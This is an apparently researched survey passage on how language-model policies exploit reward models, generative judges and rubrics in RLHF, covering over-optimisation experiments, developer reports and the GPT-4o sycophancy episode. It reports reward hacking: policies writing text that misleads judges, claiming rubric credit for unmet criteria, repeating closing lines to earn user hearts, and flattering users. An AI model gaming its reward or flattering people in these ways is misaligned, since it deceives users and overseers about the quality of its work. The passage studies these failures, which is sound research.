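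Rubrics can also contain mistakes. One science question from Gunjal and colleagues asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently meaning emulsifiers. The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do, so an answer could lose those points for stating that immulcifiers don't exist.

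## Experiments on how models exploit each kind of reward

Held-out accuracy measures how well a preference model judges answers similar to its training data, but policy training makes high-scoring answers more common, including bad ones that the model scores highly by mistake. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a policy's answers is bad but outscores every good answer. These errors barely affect accuracy, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled answers would select a bad one about 63% of the time. To detect such failures, researchers have to optimise against the preference model and measure the quality of the resulting answers separately.

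### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling.

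The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

PPO: d · (α − β · log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. Under PPO, the gold score peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the score reaches its peak of 1.79 at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting value at a divergence of about 148. Lowering β to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.24 and moves it to a divergence of 41.

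Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

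Random error in the proxy can't fully explain these curves. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point better than average, but expected quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong in a consistent direction on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

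Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a formula for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters very well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

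Other researchers have questioned how these experiments measure quality. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most, so it compares whole distributions of scores. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies used artificial gold scores because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to supply scores during training. Gao and colleagues point out that their own design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

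### Whether accuracy predicts training results

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results much better than PPO results. This fits the same pattern, since best-of-N sampling stays close to the starting policy. In their PPO experiments, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and reward models of very different accuracy raised that average to about 60, roughly the score of a comparable DPO model. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different base models or different training prompts. They found that other benchmarks also predicted PPO results weakly, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

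They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which shows how good a policy became but not how quickly it got worse if training continued. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. The reward variance measures how much the scores differ among the answers that the policy actually gives. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can still give these answers nearly equal scores.

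Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, and their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 0.14 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and a training step changes that parameter by the answer's probability times its score minus the average score. After one step of size 1, A's probability rises from 33.3% to 33.6% with model 1 and to 39.1% with model 2. The average true value rises from 0.5 to 0.502 with model 1 and to 0.535 with model 2. The gain with model 2 is about 16 times as large, even though model 2 wrongly scores C above B.

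Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so model 1 is at least as good as model 2 under this method for any set of answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would also remove most of model 1's disadvantage but could magnify noise.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. All the models used the same scale, so differences in variance didn't just reflect different units. The table shows some of the models.

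| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its scores improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the training prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are imprecise because they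 come from only six reward models.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' top reward models failed with a policy from a different base model.

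Variance also matters when comparing forms of preference model, because judges that give whole-number scores often produce ties, as do rubrics with a few yes-or-no criteria.

### Judges with and without written reasoning

Two studies from 2026 trained policies against judges that reason in writing and judges that don't, and reached opposite results.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score directly, much like a single-score reward model, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, because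 this separates answers more finely than whole-number scores do.

The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold judge scored the resulting policies.

| Judge | Size | Agreement | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Direct score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 14B | 89.7 | Low |
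| Reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 8B | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 8B | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement didn't predict the final scores of the policies trained with it. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies with low final scores, and the one with the lowest agreement produced policies with high scores. All the direct judges led to over-optimisation. Larger ones delayed it and let scores peak higher. A KL penalty did not prevent it.

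The high scores were misleading, however. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. When the researchers read about 100 of one policy's answers, they found it had learned to write text that misleads judges instead of doing what users asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter this didn't fix the problem. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

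Gao and colleagues did not expect this kind of manipulation, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might not hold once it appeared. A rising gold score is therefore no longer enough to show that quality is rising. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which supplied much of the evidence for pairwise models and checklists, have the same problem because they use language models as judges.

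Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 8-billion-parameter judges that compared answers in pairs. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, and the direct judge 90.0%. The policy trained with the direct judge still over-optimised, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge still got high scores by misleading judges. Training also took about six times as long as with judges that scored single answers.

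In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It gave its verdicts without reasoning. They used these verdicts to train smaller pairwise judges, both with and without written reasoning, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies with online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly picks the better of two new answers from the current policy.

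The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. In five of the eight, the lead was too large to be explained by chance in the choice of comparisons. By the end of the run, policies had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less effective for training policies. One reasoning judge trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than a later version did at 82.3%.

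The direct judges may have had an advantage because the gold judge was also a direct judge from the same model family. Another Qwen3 model, also judging without reasoning, preferred the answers from direct judging in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Policies with high gold scores could still write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a direct judge had the same opening line.

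In both studies, policies scored better when they were trained with judges more like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and reasoning judges did well only if they had learned to imitate its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that didn't reason, and direct judges usually did better. The studies also differ in subject and training method, so it's uncertain whether similarity to the gold judge explains the results. Neither study shows that reasoning judges or direct judges would produce answers that people like better.

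### Rubrics under training

A policy can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting criteria that leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested for both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the answers on the same rubrics.

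Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6% and was still improving at the end.

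Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for partly met criteria, credited content that an answer only implied, and accepted related content in place of what the rubric required.

A strong judge didn't solve the second problem. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy to the original model, but judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The judges without rubrics could also be wrong, but language-model judges usually favour longer answers, which would have helped the trained policy.

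In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the gold judge. In one run, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on a hard version of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On a set of research questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

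Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on the same ones every time. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. With half the criteria left out, the average gold score over the last 200 steps rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on the research questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method slows over-optimisation more than it improves the best policy.

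Both studies detect exploitation by comparing a training judge with stronger judges, which can also make mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds known biases to a judge, so the researchers know in advance what the policy might exploit. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with an ordinary reward model, so their results show that policies can exploit rubrics, but not whether policies take longer to exploit rubrics than a single score.

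### Separating the form from the size

A richer preference model may seem better because it is more accurate, because a policy can train against it for longer before exploiting it, or only because it is larger or uses more computation. The table shows what each study held constant.

| Study | What differed | Same model size? | Same computation per judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The size of single-score models | No | No |
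| Liu and colleagues | Direct or reasoning judges | Yes, at 4B and 8B | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Direct judge with or without rubrics | Yes, 14B | Nearly |
| Raychev and colleagues | Direct or reasoning pairwise judges | Yes, at five sizes | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak or strong rubric judge | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | All criteria or a random selection | Yes | Yes |

The best-supported claim is that written reasoning makes judges more accurate, as it did in both studies that compared judges of the same size. There is less support for the claim that it makes them last longer, because the same two studies disagree on this and neither asked people to judge the answers.

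Size alone clearly affects how well a reward model or judge works. Larger single-score models held up longer against exploitation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, as did larger direct judges in Liu and colleagues'. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a 14-billion-parameter direct judge trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better than a 4-billion-parameter judge did, although the larger judge was also several times the size of the policy. Comparing a small reward model with a large judge therefore gives only weak evidence about which form works better.

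Computation is harder to rule out as an explanation, but Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens per answer it judged. If the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote as many, and the prompt and answer came to 500 tokens, it used about as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter direct judge. Yet of these two judges, only the reasoning judge produced policies with high gold scores. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained only by reinforcement learning probably used more computation than the direct judge, and its policies still scored low. Access to the gold judge's reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than computation.

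Single-score models can also become harder to exploit without changing form. Joint Bradley-Terry and multi-objective training reduced over-optimisation even when developers used only the Bradley-Terry score. Duan and colleagues also report less over-optimisation with a score built from a few active factors, which is meant to stop the model relying on features such as length. If an experiment compares a new judge only with a plain Bradley-Terry model, researchers could therefore attribute a gain to the judge's form when a better single-score model would also have achieved it.

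## What developers' reports and incidents show

Researchers ran most of these experiments on policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Companies train much larger models, and some publish reports on how they do it. These reports show which kinds of preference model work well enough for a released product, but rarely whether another kind would have worked better, because developers seldom train the same large model twice to compare them.

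### Llama 2 and Llama 3

For Llama 2, Meta trained two single-score reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because these qualities sometimes conflict and a single model may struggle to predict both (*Llama 2*, 2023). Each model did best on its own kind of data. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the figures were 62.8% and 64.5%.

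Meta switched between the two scores instead of adding them. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. It then converted the chosen score to log-odds and rescaled it.

If an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.14 for safety, its reward before rescaling is −1.8. With a safety score of 0.16, the reward is 2.2, and raising the safety score further does not change it. The rule resembles the limit on harm in Safe RLHF, but it applies to each answer rather than to the average across answers. The rule depended on an imperfect safety model. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it.

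*Llama 2* assumes that a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better policy. Malik and colleagues later found that accuracy predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, but was a poor predictor of PPO results. Meta used its reward models mainly to pick answers. For the first four of five versions, it sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the policy to imitate the one with the highest score. It added PPO only in the fifth.

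For Llama 3, Meta kept a single-score reward model but didn't use its score as a reward. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the model to select sampled answers as training examples, then trained the policy with DPO. For mathematics, it removed examples with faulty reasoning by using reward models that score each step of a solution.

Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade code samples, with one point for correctness and one for style. At first it kept only the samples that earned both points. This removed too many of the hardest problems and lowered benchmark results, so Meta revised some of the answers to those problems until they earned both points.

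### Mixed rewards in 2025

DeepSeek used two single-score reward models for general questions when it trained its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It assigned every general question to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so it did not have to weigh one score against the other.

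Other developers began to use written criteria. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with a mix of reward types, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compared its own answers against rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists both models, along with GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, as commercial systems that use rubric-like criteria. GLM-5's developers defined criteria for their chat and role-playing data, including creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

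Not all of these examples show that rubrics have replaced reward models, because a developer can use criteria to choose training data without turning them into a reward. The survey also warns that developers often document these practices only partially.

### Nemotron 3 Nano's judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a generative judge used for a released model. The policy has about 32 billion parameters. The judge, built from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, is about seven times as large.

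The judge reads a conversation and two possible replies, and reasons about the replies' strengths and weaknesses. It then scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO on two sets of human preferences and some artificial safety data. The reward for each judgement was

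−10 · F − |error in the first score| − |error in the second score| − |error in the ranking|,

where F is 1 if the judge broke the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 3 for both replies and a ranking of 3, which slightly favours the first. A judge that gives the right scores but a ranking of 4 picks the wrong winner and earns −1. A judge that gives scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 2 picks the right winner but earns −2. RM-R1's training, by contrast, rewarded only the right verdict.

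During policy training, NVIDIA sampled 16 replies to each of 128 prompts at every step. It arranged each prompt's replies in a circle and compared each reply only with the next, which took 16 judgements per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 judgements per prompt, or 15,360 per step.

If the judge gives two replies the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. The first reply gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. Each reply's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. The table shows an invented example with four replies.

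| Comparison | Scores | Ranking | Scores after breaking ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 |
| B, then C | 4 and 4 | 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| C, then D | 3 and 2 | 2 | 3 and 2 |
| D, then A | 2 and 5 | 6 | 2 and 5 |

A's base reward is 4.5, B's is 3.75, C's is 3.25 and D's is 2. The ranking affects the reward only when the scores are tied.

Each reply comes first in one comparison and second in the other. If the judge always adds the same amount to the first reply's score, every average rises equally, and GRPO removes this increase when it subtracts the group's mean. However, the circle compares each reply with only two of the other 15. If the judge only picked winners, a mediocre reply placed between two bad ones would do as well as the best reply in the group. Scores from 1 to 5 reduce this problem, since the judge can give a mediocre reply a 3 even when it wins. But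 the judge still reads replies in pairs, so a reply's score may depend on the replies it is paired with.

NVIDIA found that responses quickly got longer when it trained on the base reward. Most of the added length was in the policy's reasoning before its final answer, and the judge isn't given that reasoning. NVIDIA therefore added two adjustments for length, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Each gives the shortest response in the group half a point more than the longest, with the others in between. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer can each earn another half point if their base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile.

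Suppose one response has a base reward of 4.5 and is the longest in both parts, while another has a base reward of 4 and is the shortest in both. The adjustments favour the shorter response by one point, so it scores half a point higher overall, even without the bonuses. The adjustments are the same whether the shortest and longest responses differ by 10 tokens or 10,000. NVIDIA compares lengths within a group to avoid penalising questions that need long answers, and reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

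NVIDIA chose a generative judge because earlier studies had found that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. It doesn't report training a policy against a Bradley-Terry model at this training stage, so its account adds no direct evidence for those findings.

### How the judge changed in Super and Ultra

NVIDIA changed the judge for two larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a judge that can follow written principles, which let NVIDIA guide the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a new judge built from Ultra itself.

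| | Nano, December 2025 | Super, March 2026 | Ultra, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 32B | 121B | 550B |
| Model behind the judge | Qwen3, 235B | Qwen3, 235B | Ultra, 550B |
| Written principles | No | Yes | Yes, when provided |
| Main use of the judge | A separate RLHF stage | Most of reinforcement learning, then a final RLHF stage | Training a specialist in chat |

NVIDIA changed the model it used as a judge because larger policies were increasingly exploiting the judge's weaknesses, especially when the judge was smaller or less capable. The company found that reasoning judges reduced the problem but still failed in many cases. Gao and colleagues had found that a policy's size barely affected when quality peaked, but their policies were much weaker. NVIDIA gives no measurements of the exploitation, so its observation is hard to compare with the earlier finding.

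When Ultra's judge receives several principles, it gives two scores and a ranking for each one, and then an overall judgement. NVIDIA uses only the overall scores as the reward. The separate judgements may improve the overall one, but the policy doesn't receive them. NVIDIA also trained the chat specialist in several rounds, looking for weaknesses after each one and collecting data to correct them. By changing the principles, NVIDIA could redirect the judge without retraining it.

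### DeepSeek-V4's judge

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *DeepSeek V4*. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says it no longer uses conventional single-score reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics and uses a generative judge to evaluate the policy's outputs.

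DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the policy both to answer and to judge its own answers, and argues that this brings the policy's reasoning ability into its judgements. This avoids NVIDIA's problem of a policy that outgrows its judge. But the two roles may share blind spots, since a policy that gets a fact wrong in an answer could easily approve the same mistake when judging.

DeepSeek replaced the single-score model with a judge but kept a single number as the training signal, because it trained the policy with GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't specify the judge's scoring scale or how the judge combines criteria.

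DeepSeek reports that the judge scores answers robustly and works better while using only a few human labels, but it gives no comparison with a single-score model to support this. DeepSeek's contrast between the judge and reward models that need extensive human annotation is also weaker than it looks, because R1's helpfulness model had learned from comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA also reduced the judge's role at the end of training. Each company trained more than ten specialist models and then combined their abilities in one final model. The final model writes answers, and a specialist in the subject supplies the probability that it would have given to each token. For Ultra, the training signal for a token is

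log( specialist's probability / final model's probability ).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 40% and the final model gives it 10%, the signal is log 4, or about 1.39, so training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is −1.39. At this stage, the judge influences the final model only through what the specialists have already learned from the judge's scores. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version that compares the probabilities of every possible token, not just the one the final model wrote.

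### A single-score model in 2026

Amazon was still using an ordinary single-score reward model in September 2026. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter policy in eight stages. They used a judge with a rubric for instruction following. For the general quality of answers, they used the single-score model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, with GRPO and a length penalty. They put this stage last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit how long the policy trained against it.

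When Chang and colleagues trained a model on an unfiltered set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, its coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, because the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. It also couldn't detect whether answers met complex sets of requirements. Chang and colleagues eventually used 75,815 of Anthropic's prompts, after filtering out those with missing or broken answers.

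NVIDIA had used its generative judge to train Nemotron 3 Nano on prompts from HelpSteer3. This may mean generative judges handle difficult prompts better. But NVIDIA's judge was almost 30 times as large as Amazon's reward model and had been trained on human judgements from the same dataset, so the difference may come from size or training data rather than the type of model.

The length penalty shows another difficulty with Bradley-Terry scores. It lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive. Because these scores have no fixed zero point, an equally valid set could be mostly negative, and the penalty would then rarely apply. Chang and colleagues themselves caution that scores have no shared zero across datasets.

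The final run still improved the policy on Arena-Hard, where another language model judged the answers. Its win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Results on the other tests Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. A small single-score model was therefore still useful in 2026, at least for a short final stage on suitable prompts.

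### Why finished models are hard to compare

Amazon also tested Nemotron 3 Super with the same judge and prompts. Both policies use about 12 billion parameters per token, so the results might seem to be a comparison of a single-score model with a generative judge.

| Policy | Preference model in RLHF | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air, before RLHF | None yet | 83.1% | 38.6% |
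| Rufus-Air, finished | Single score, 8B | 89.1% | 53.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Generative judge, 235B | 74.5% | 61.5% |

Rufus-Air leads on hard prompts, but it already did before its RLHF stage, so the reward model can't explain most of that lead. Nemotron leads on creative writing, but the two policies started from different base models and learned from different examples. To isolate the effect of the preference model, a developer would have to train copies of one policy that differ only in the preference model used.

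Such tests, called ablations, are expensive, and companies choose which results to publish. Chang and colleagues complain that most reports leave out details another team would need, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations. Their account of failed runs is useful partly because reports on finished models usually focus on what worked.

Developers also choose preference models for reasons other than quality. Amazon wanted an open reward model so that others could reproduce its work, and NVIDIA used only the commercially usable parts of one preference dataset. NVIDIA has released the judges for all three Nemotron 3 models, so other researchers could train two copies of the same policy, one against one of these judges and the other against a single-score model.

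### Training on users' hearts

Meta ran a controlled experiment with a reward based on feedback from its chatbot's users. Users can mark a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a single-score model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million examples selected so that 10% had one.

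The model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn Love Reactions, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real Love Reactions. However, the model tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety score to offset those low scores.

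They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three gave a helpfulness score a weight of 0.7 and a safety score a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each score applied to its own set of prompts, so the policy had to balance the three goals across its training as a whole.

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. Compared with a weight of zero, Love Reactions were 9.7% more common with a weight of 0.1 and 28% more common with a weight of 0.3. If the usual rate is 1 in 1,000 messages, a 28% rise is about one extra Love Reaction for every 3,600 messages.

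The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, while the safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but too much training on hearts also made it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answer. Although the model predicted reactions almost perfectly, a policy trained against it could still exploit it.

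Because the three versions differed only in one weight, Han and colleagues can attribute these changes to the new reward. But they measured success mainly by the reaction they had trained the policy to produce. They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, though this correlation doesn't show that training for hearts makes people return.

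### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

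OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), describes a reward that combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

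As with ArmoRM's weights, changing the relative weight of each signal can change which answer scores higher. A flattering answer that scores below an honest one on the primary signal can score above it overall if thumbs-up data is given enough weight.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how many signals it uses, their real weights, or whether the primary one comes from a single-score model, a judge or something else. The episode therefore can't show whether another form of preference model would have prevented the problem. It does show that using several signals isn't enough to prevent such problems, since a new signal can weaken the influence of one that was working.

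The thumbs data may not have been the main cause either. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested individually, and it says only that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have measured that signal's effect.

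The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs data as part of how it teaches its models, while in the second it says the update introduced an additional reward based on this data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took this to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs data this way. Lowe considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

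OpenAI's checks before the release had looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch covered sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so part of the evaluation used the same kind of feedback as the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.
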